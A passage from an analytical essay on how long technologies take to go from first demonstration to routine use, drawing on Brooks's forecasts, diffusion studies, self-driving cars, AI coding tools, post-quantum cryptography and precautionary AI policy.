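This many trials may be affordable in a simulation. Peng and colleagues report one run that cost $0.58, and 2,995 runs at that price would cost about $1,700. But to show that an agent can plan real weddings with 99.9% reliability, its developers would need 2,995 couples willing to take part, and every wedding would have to go well.

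The trials must also be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running one task 2,995 times can establish reliability at that task but is weak evidence of reliability at others. Milletarì and Kundu show that repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty from an agent's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from testing a limited selection of tasks. In their example of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time overall, running 20 tasks 100 times each would leave a typical error of about 6 percentage points. Running 100 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 5 points, with a twentieth as many runs.

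Developers often replace a model before anyone could collect that much evidence from real use, and the old model's record applies to the new one only to the extent that the two are similar. Once a popular product is on sale, it can go through 2,995 trials in minutes, but then its customers discover the failures.

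## How long does a first success take to become routine use, and what sets the pace?

Brooks, who has worked in robotics for almost five decades, expects a robot to take at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and 99.9% reliable, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. A robot first demonstrated in a laboratory in 2026 would reach 99.9% in 2036 at the earliest, 99.99% in 2046 and 99.999% in 2056.

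Brooks gave a longer figure to the magazine Luckbox (2019), saying that it was too early to turn something into a practical product if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory 30 years earlier. The two figures agree if a practical product needs five nines, but some products need fewer. A robot vacuum cleaner is still worth buying if it gets stuck once in a thousand runs, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for car crashes. Brooks based both figures on his experience, not on a set of measured cases.

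Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) separates four processes that he thinks people confuse when forecasting. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype about it can build in months. Mass adoption of a well-engineered product takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. Once an idea works in the laboratory, researchers may improve it every six months, and people wrongly expect customers to adopt it at the same speed.

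Brooks's example for software is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. ChatGPT is a clear exception. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users less than three years later. Brooks points out that language models followed sixty years of research, but in his own scheme that research came before the product existed, so it doesn't explain why people adopted ChatGPT so quickly.

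### Dates for things nobody had demonstrated

Brooks also makes forecasts that the dated reading would forbid. In a list that he promised to review every year until 2050, Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, gave separate dates for some laboratory demonstrations and the products that would follow:

| Capability | Laboratory demonstration | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | 2030 (expensive), 2035 (affordable) |
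| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | 2028 |
| A conversational agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't become repetitive | 2023 | 2025 |

Apart from the 2025 date for deployed conversational agents, these dates all mean "no earlier than". The gaps between demonstration and product are all shorter than ten years, and most are four years or less. But a product can come long after its earliest date, so these gaps aren't expected delays and don't necessarily contradict Brooks's rule for robots. He did have reason to expect a short delay for the conversational agent, because millions of homes already had a smart speaker to run it on.

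To make his predictions, he asked how much of a technology already existed. He thought electric cars would be relatively easy, because manufacturers had a century of experience with brakes, seats, windscreen wipers and most of the other parts. A hyperloop, which would carry passengers through a tube at hundreds of miles per hour, would need new designs for almost everything, and nobody had demonstrated anything close to it. He predicted no regular hyperloop service before 2050. The last hyperloop companies have since shut down.

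By the summer of 2026, many of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates looked safe. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) knew of no laboratory robot that could cope with an ordinary cluttered home, and of none that could dependably do even one task in caring for an elderly person, such as helping them out of bed. These forecasts about undemonstrated capabilities were correct and came from a method he had stated beforehand, so they count against the dated reading. They are weak evidence, though, because Brooks marks his own predictions and because a consistent pessimist would also have scored well, since most new products fail to arrive in any given year.

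He has had less success predicting when things *will* happen. He expected weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but both companies that offer such flights have paused them. He now thinks his prediction that some major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 is in "grave danger". Even his correct prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027 was too hopeful, since they made up less than 8.5% in 2025.

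The public was using ChatGPT before 2023, his earliest date for a conversational agent that avoids "recognizable and repeated patterns". People may disagree about whether its first version met that condition.

### The long nose

Bill Buxton, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a similar rule for computing. In *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008), he argued that most of the work behind a seemingly new product happens over many years before the public hears of it. On a graph of activity against time, this period looks like a long, low nose in front of the peak.

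Buxton used the computer mouse as an example. William English and Doug Engelbart built the first one in about 1965. Xerox's research centre adopted a version around 1973, and the first commercial computer with a mouse, as far as Buxton knew, came out in 1980. Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to the public's attention in 1984, but it became ubiquitous only with Windows 95, thirty years after the first one worked. Buxton also cited a history of computing technologies by his colleague Butler Lampson, in which technologies typically took 20 years to go from inception to a billion-dollar industry, and 30 was not unusual.

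Buxton concluded that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. This supports a version of the rule under discussion, because it implies that forecasters should look for the next decade's important technologies among existing ones. But he required only that the basic concept be known, not that anyone had made it work. Lampson's list also contained only successes, so it can show that billion-dollar industries usually have long histories, but not how many equally old ideas never became industries.

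The age of a technology also depends on where one starts counting. ChatGPT breaks the rule if one counts from the design it was based on, which was five years old, but satisfies it if one counts from neural networks, which were decades old. The rule is very hard to refute if people can choose the starting point after seeing the result.

### Measured delays

Other researchers have defined the start and end of the delay in advance. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied 13 technologies, from cars to cash machines. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use reached 20% of its eventual peak, or 20% of the latest figure if use was still growing.

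The median delay was 32 years, close to Buxton's figure for the mouse. The shortest was 20 years, for LCD televisions, and the longest was 69, for cars. Technologies for generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the others. They may have taken longer because power stations last for decades, so their owners seldom need to replace them.

The spread matters more to a forecaster than the median. Compact fluorescent bulbs and LCD televisions took five years to get from the laboratory to the market, while solar panels took 37. Once on sale, video recorders took eight years to reach widespread use and cars took 46. Someone who used the median of 32 years to predict when a new technology would reach widespread use could easily be wrong by more than a decade, even if they knew it would eventually succeed. Real forecasters don't know whether a technology will succeed, and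 Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures.

Their definition of widespread use also affects the results. It gives a date of 1954 for cars in the United States, because Americans later owned so many more of them. But Americans already had over 20 million cars by 1930, which most people would call routine use.

Economists have measured a different delay, from a technology's invention to its arrival in each country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and estimated an average of 41 years. The averages for single technologies ranged from 117 years for mechanised spindles to two years for 4G mobile networks, with personal computers at 14 years.

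These figures measure when a technology arrives in a country, so a country can have a short delay and still use the technology very little. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies, on average, about half as intensively as advanced ones.

The results show that the delay was about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halved roughly every 62 years. When a reader suggested to Brooks that adoption was speeding up, he called this the "this time is different mistake". The reader was right about the direction, but at that rate a 30-year delay would take about 200 years to shrink to three.

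Fink and colleagues found a much faster decline after 1990, but their only technologies from that period were three generations of mobile network, which they counted from commercial launch, after years of development. The choice of starting point matters for older technologies too. Gross and colleagues dated wind power from 1957, while Fink and colleagues dated it from the first reliable multi-megawatt turbine in 1978. The delay therefore changes by 21 years depending on what counts as a working instance.

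Some changes happen much faster than any of these averages. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises a study of ten energy transitions that took between one and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. France, for example, moved to nuclear electricity in about a decade. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that such cases usually involve a new technology replacing an old one, a technology already used elsewhere, or large and obvious benefits for the buyer. If they are right, a forecaster should expect a short delay when a product fits into an existing system, and a long one when other people must first build roads, pass laws or learn new habits.

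### What an adoption curve needs

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published what is now the standard model of how a new product spreads. He assumed that some people buy a product whatever others do, while others buy it because they see that people already have it. Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time t, and f(t) the rate at which that share is growing. Then:

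f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the remaining buyers are making their first purchase. The coefficient p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. At launch nobody owns the product, so F is zero and the rate is just p. It rises as more people buy. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

F(t) = [1 − exp(−(p + q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t)]

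Typical values from past consumer products are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, when time is measured in years. A product with these values reaches 20% of its eventual buyers after 3.6 years, hits peak sales after a little over six, and reaches 90% of buyers after almost 12.

To turn these shares into sales, a forecaster also needs m, the number of people who will eventually buy. The forecaster can't estimate p, q or m from a first success, and even a few years of sales may not be enough, as two imaginary products show. The first has the typical values of p and q and 100,000 eventual buyers. The second has a p of 0.003 and a million eventual buyers.

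| Years on sale | Total buyers, first product | Total buyers, second product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 16,600 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| 10 | 81,000 | 261,000 |

Although the second product will eventually sell ten times as many units as the first, their total sales after three years differ by only about 10%, which a good Christmas or a new advertisement could explain.

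Before a product has any sales, forecasters usually borrow p and q from a similar product and estimate m from a survey or the size of an existing market. This works well if the two products are closely alike, as successive generations of television are. It is much harder for something like a household robot. A forecaster could compare it to a video recorder, because it is a machine bought for the home, or to a car, because it is expensive and moves around among people. In the study by Gross and colleagues, the video recorder took eight years to go from first sale to widespread use, and the car took 46.

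Gross and colleagues similarly note that the usual theories of innovation don't explicitly provide a way to calculate in advance how long the process will take. This supports the dated reading's caution about predicting dates before a first success. But it also suggests that the first success is the wrong dividing line, because the useful evidence for dating adoption comes from close analogues, which may exist before the first success, and from early sales, which may not begin until many years after it.

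Sometimes people don't adopt a technology even though it works and they need it. By the early 1990s engineers knew that the internet's 32-bit addresses, which allow about four billion devices, would run out, and by 1996 they had defined a replacement, IPv6. Brooks says his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but 99% of traffic still used the old system in 2014. Nobody had to switch, because engineers had found ways to share the old addresses between many devices.

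### Thirty-nine years of self-driving cars

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 km along a public freeway at 90 km/h, with people aboard who kept their hands off the controls. This demonstrated freeway driving but not driving in general, since a freeway has no junctions or pedestrians. A taxi service requires even more, because it also has to pick passengers up, drop them off and deal with them when something goes wrong.

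Twenty years later DARPA, a US military research agency, held the Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to navigate traffic on the streets of a closed air base. Six finished. Brooks thinks this was when people began to take driverless cars seriously as a practical idea.

Many of the forecasts that followed were too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use a self-driving car within five years. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In the summer of 2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following them.

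In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why progress had taken so long. Karpathy recalled riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. This case is awkward for the comparative reading because a flawless demonstration led even an expert in the field to expect a product much too soon.

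Karpathy now says that demonstrations don't impress him, because one that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability (99% is the second). He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. That is four to six times as fast as Brooks's ten years per nine, but Karpathy was guessing, and Brooks's figure includes the time needed to make the robot cheap enough to sell.

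Patel says that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. If an average trip is five miles long, that is one mistake in 80,000 trips, a success rate of almost five nines (99.999%). Under Brooks's rule, reaching five nines takes 30 years, and 30 years after Dickmanns's drive was 2017. Late that year, Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, began running cars with nobody inside them on public roads in Arizona. The match is impressive, but it can't test the rule, because Brooks had often used Dickmanns's van to explain how slow such progress is.

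Waymo's growth since then has been steady but slow. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By 2025 it was operating in five major cities and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026. In August 2026 Brooks put the number of vehicles it may operate in San Francisco at about 4,000, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July they contributed to traffic jams that lasted for hours.

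The safety record so far is good. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo did the analysis itself but published the method. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is no higher.

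People still dispute whether Waymo's cars really drive themselves. Brooks reports that customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Karpathy told Patel that such services have moved the person out of sight rather than really removing them, though he added that he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.

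This dispute determines whether one of Brooks's main forecasts has failed. In 2018 he said no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Most of Waymo's customers in San Francisco would probably say they already have one. Brooks can reply that people still intervene, and that a Waymo recently dropped him off somewhere other than his house, even though he spent over 20 minutes talking to customer support.

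Remote help also affects how fast the service can grow, because companies have to pay for it. A fleet of 4,000 cars needs 400 remote workers on duty if each can look after ten cars, but only 40 if each can look after a hundred. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, therefore expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed.

### AI that writes code

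The history of AI programming is much shorter. In October 2023, researchers introduced SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of them. By the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, was 80.9%.

Software companies now report that AI writes much of their code. Google said in October 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

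Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the tools. The share of code AI writes also differs from the share of work it does, because programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build, finding out why something has failed and agreeing on changes with other people. AI may write more code than a person would for the same job, which would raise its share without replacing any more labour. Anthropic is also not a typical firm, since its staff build Claude and have strong reasons to use it.

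Even allowing generously for all this, programmers were using AI routinely less than three years after the best model could solve almost none of these problems. One reason is that they had started using AI before it could complete whole tasks. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, came out in 2021. It had over a million paying users by October 2023, when the best model scored 2% on SWE-bench. A forecaster who waited for AI to fix software by itself would have missed this early adoption.

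### Why code spread faster than cars

The main difference is that a programmer can check the result before using it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI's attempt takes five minutes. A programmer who tries the AI first, and does the work by hand if it fails, will spend 5 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average, where p is the AI's success rate. This is less than an hour whenever p is above about 8%, so a tool that fails nine times in ten can still save time.

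The result holds only if checking is quick. If checking takes half an hour, the AI has to succeed more than half the time to save time overall. Programmers can also misjudge how much time they are saving. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then.

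A passenger in a driverless taxi can't check a turn before the car makes it or undo a crash. Someone supervising from behind the wheel can prevent some accidents, but saves no time. So self-driving cars needed several nines of reliability (99.99%, for example) before anyone could sell rides without a driver. Coding tools were useful even below 90%, because a programmer can check their output before using it and undo most mistakes.

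Karpathy thinks the contrast is less sharp than this. A mistake in a hobby project may not matter, but one in a company's live software could expose the personal records of millions of people, and he thinks the possible harm is almost unlimited. AI also produces code very quickly, so an agent that made a serious mistake only once in the equivalent of seven years of human work would still make one fairly often. He thinks important software will also need a long series of nines of reliability.

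Code is also much easier to test than driving. A developer can run a new program thousands of times in an afternoon, in a copy of the real system, and discard every version that fails. SWE-bench also checks code by running automatic tests. Developers can use the same tests to train the next model, because the results show which attempts succeeded. Engineers test driving in simulators too, but a simulator contains only the situations they thought of or recorded, and rare situations that nobody expected are the most likely to cause a crash.

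Hardware slows adoption further. A company with enough computing power can immediately give a million programmers access to a model. Waymo has to buy cars, fit them with sensors, and find people to clean, charge and repair them before it can serve more passengers. Karpathy says that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical.

Driverless cars also need permission from regulators, who can withdraw it. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service about a year later. Most programmers need only their employer's consent to use an AI.

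With only two cases, it is hard to say how much each of these five differences contributed. Patel suggests another: developers of self-driving cars had to solve basic problems of perception and common sense for which today's models have general solutions. If so, the next AI product might spread faster than Waymo did, even if its mistakes have serious consequences. Karpathy only partly agrees, because he thinks those models still have many gaps.

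### Developers and everyone else

Most firms have been slower than programmers to use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used it in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services. The Bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function. The share answering yes to the broader question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026.

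An S-curve through the last two figures reaches 50% after about three and a half more years, but rounding in the percentages alone could move that to anywhere from about two and a half to four and a half years. Using AI once in two weeks is also a much lower standard than routine use. A firm where one employee asks a chatbot to improve an email counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI agents.

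These firms can buy the same models as Anthropic, so a lack of capability explains only part of the gap. Brooks observes that some businesses wait to see how a new technology works for others, and some don't want to change how they work. A restaurant or a building firm may also have few tasks that a language model can do. And software companies have staff who can connect an AI to their systems, repair the connection when it fails and tell good output from bad.

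The Census figures and the companies' reports are therefore compatible, but they would lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who looked only at software companies would expect AI to be everywhere within a year or two, while one who looked only at the average firm might not notice that a whole profession had changed how it works.

### Assisting and replacing people

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, US regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for medical images, but hospitals still employ radiologists and many struggle to find enough. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

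He already had working examples, since neural networks could recognise objects in photographs and researchers were beginning to apply them to scans. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. A tool that finds tumours can become routine without doing any of these other tasks, and if it makes each scan quicker and cheaper to read, doctors may order more scans.

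Driving followed the same pattern. Carmakers were selling adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, in the 1990s, decades before anyone could hail a driverless car. Assistance can arrive early because a person handles whatever the machine can't. To replace that person, the machine must also handle the rare and difficult cases, so the date when people start using it as an assistant is a poor guide to when they will be able to use it unsupervised.

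## Should decisions wait for a demonstration?

All three readings of the rule are about what people may believe, but people also have to decide what to do before a demonstration happens. A government that waits for one is also forecasting that it will still have time to respond afterwards. Someone who accepts the dated reading can't make that forecast, because it is a claim about timing. So even if the rule is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should wait.

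### When a 5% chance is enough

The simplest rule is to act if p × L > C, where p is the probability of a loss, L is the amount of the loss that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose a company that makes electronic locks thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will learn to open them remotely in the next ten years. Such an attack would cost the company $100 million, and a $2 million redesign would prevent it. The expected loss is 5% × $100 million = $5 million, so the company should redesign the locks, even though it is 95% sure the attack won't happen. The redesign is worth the money at any probability above 2%.

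This calculation compares acting now with never acting. But the company might be able to wait until someone demonstrates the attack, redesign the locks then, and still prevent 80% of the loss. Waiting would then cost an average of 5% × ($2 million + $20 million) = $1.1 million, which is less than the cost of redesigning now. If a late redesign would prevent only half the loss, waiting would cost an average of $2.6 million, and the company should act at once. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much of the loss the company can still prevent after the demonstration.

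The rule also doesn't show where the probability came from. Suppose the company asks ten equally credible engineers, and nine put the chance at 0.1% while one puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, but almost all of it comes from one person. The company should still use the average if it has to decide today, but if it has a month, it should find out what the tenth engineer knows. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, similarly warns that "means are misleading" when estimates of a probability span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole range of possibilities.

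Uncertainty about a probability causes the most trouble when the possible loss is enormous. Preventing a $10 trillion loss is worth up to $10 million if its probability is one in a million, but only $10,000 if it is one in a billion. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for an unprecedented event. Even for likelier events, the range of estimates can be too wide to settle a decision. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, for example, ran from 1% to 18%, with some below the lock maker's 2% and some above it.

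### Preparing for a machine that doesn't exist

Governments are already replacing much of the world's encryption because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it, although nobody is known to have built one. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

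In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it. His method looks for a repeating pattern. For example, with N = 15 and the chosen number 7, dividing 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1. The sequence then repeats, so its period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

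For a 617-digit number, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number's length. Doubling the key length would therefore make the attack only about eight times as long, so longer keys are a poor defence.

Researchers at IBM factored 15 with a seven-qubit device in 2001 (a *qubit* is the quantum equivalent of a bit). This demonstrated Shor's method but did not break a real code. There is little doubt about the theory. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) even sets out the attack on RSA-2048 in a form that software can check, though it assumes a machine that makes no errors. It is still uncertain whether, or when, engineers can build a machine capable of the attack.

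Estimates of how large it must be have fallen quickly. Real qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many *physical* qubits into each dependable *logical* one. These are some published estimates:

| Published | Code to break | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
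| Early 2026 ("Pinnacle") | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Elliptic-curve encryption, another common type, protects Bitcoin among other things. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) also mentions a Caltech design that might run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 atoms.

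The lowest figures assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), which gives the March estimate, notes that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has yet simulated its error correction thoroughly. It describes using half a million simpler qubits as more feasible. The October estimate, in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), depends on cat qubits, a special kind that suppresses one of the two main types of error. But the fall from 20 million qubits to under a million assumed similar hardware throughout. That twentyfold reduction came from better mathematics, so anyone tracking only the hardware would have missed it.

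### Why the date matters less than it seems

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". New encryption can't protect messages the attacker has already copied. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity consultant, told US congressional staff in November 2026 that governments often pay for better security only after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose", he warned, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

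The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until a machine can break it. An organisation's data is at risk if x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and will need ten years, from 2026 to 2036, to change its encryption. The last records it sends under the old system must stay secret until 2061. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2041, an attacker who copied those records can read them 20 years too soon. To keep all its records secret for the full 25 years, the hospital would have had to finish the change by 2016.

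The hospital only needs to judge how likely the machine is to arrive before 2061, which is much easier than predicting the year. For a shop whose records are worthless after 12 months, x + y is only 11 years, so a machine in 2041 would come too late to matter.

A sceptic about quantum computers can therefore still favour starting to change encryption early. Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, writes in *Deprecation timeline for quantum-vulnerable cryptography* that quantum experts are far too optimistic about when a machine will break RSA-2048, and that most people are far too optimistic about how quickly they can change their encryption. He wants planners to use Mosca's inequality. NIST, the US standards agency, found that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

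NIST published the first three replacement standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which show who issued a document or software update and whether anyone has altered it. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* describes the final version of NIST's timetable, which came out on 27 October 2026. NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030, when people may still use them at their own risk, and forbid them under its standards after 2035.

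The most sensitive US federal systems have to move sooner. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, tells agencies to change those systems' key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their signatures in 2031. Vought writes that a code-breaking quantum computer "is not yet known to exist". On 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

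It makes sense to deal with keys before most signatures. An attacker can't forge a signature until the machine exists, so x is zero for signatures. Signatures built into hardware are an exception, because the owner may be unable to update them after purchase.

The US government has estimated that moving its priority systems will cost about $7.1 billion. If the chance that a machine arrives in time to do harm is 5%, the move is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $142 billion of the losses such a machine would otherwise cause, or about half a percent of one year's US economic output. MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven't Fully Prepared for PQC Transition* reports that the GAO considers the odds of a machine within a decade uncertain but the possible impact "catastrophic". Much of the money would go toward replacing old systems, which agencies would presumably have to do eventually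 anyway.

One government with a single quantum computer could cause the harm, even if the machines never became routine. The first success might also be secret. Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine during the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. An organisation that waits for a demonstration may not hear of one until long after the damage is done.

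### What if the replacement is weak?

Early action can commit people to the wrong solution. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. One paper describes a quantum attack that would beat known methods, but only for keys far larger than those in use. Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, though the result lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice. Someone who had waited would have known this before choosing a standard.

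The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of cryptographers, nevertheless advised organisations not to delay. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it said that delaying would prolong their reliance on existing systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

Organisations can also limit the damage from a bad choice. They can use a *hybrid* system, which combines old and new encryption so that an attacker has to break both, though it needs more computing power and is more complicated to run. They can also design systems so that the encryption is easy to change again. Alternatives include SLH-DSA, which doesn't use lattices, and HQC, which NIST has chosen as a backup for ML-KEM.

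### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

AI policy involves a similar choice between acting early and waiting, but with much less theory to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

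Some developers have added safeguards before knowing whether they need them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other developers did much the same that year because they could not rule out such help through testing.

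This reverses the usual burden of proof by treating a capability as present until someone shows that it is absent. That is reasonable if the safeguards are cheap and the harm would be severe. It can also go too far, because tests can rarely prove that a capability is absent. By the rule of three, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failed attempts, which is impractical when each attempt means supervising a novice trying to make a pathogen in a laboratory. If developers put every model they can't clear in the top category, people will no longer be able to use the category to identify dangerous models.

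OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Reuters reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

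OpenAI took the precaution less than four weeks before it found that the model was Critical. If it had waited, its staff would have used a Critical model under weaker controls during those weeks. But OpenAI both developed the model and judged it, and one case can't show how often such precautions prove necessary. "We cannot rule it out" also describes the limits of the tests, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a demonstration of the capability.

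### The case against acting on guesses

Sayash Kapoor, who led the App Store experiment, and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they consider three ways to estimate that probability and argue that none of them works.

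People can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. They can also calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory covers future inventions and how societies will respond to them. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting numbers look more precise than they are.

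titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion about the data. A trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

A good record on ordinary questions reveals little about a forecaster's skill with rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If none of them happens, the first forecaster looks only slightly better, because that outcome is just 2.3 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. Yet a government that followed the second forecaster might spend five times as much as one that followed the first.

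Acting too early can also do harm. In 1976, after a flu outbreak at one army base, the US government feared a pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in about one in 100,000 recipients. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The officials could have made the vaccine first and waited to see whether the virus spread.

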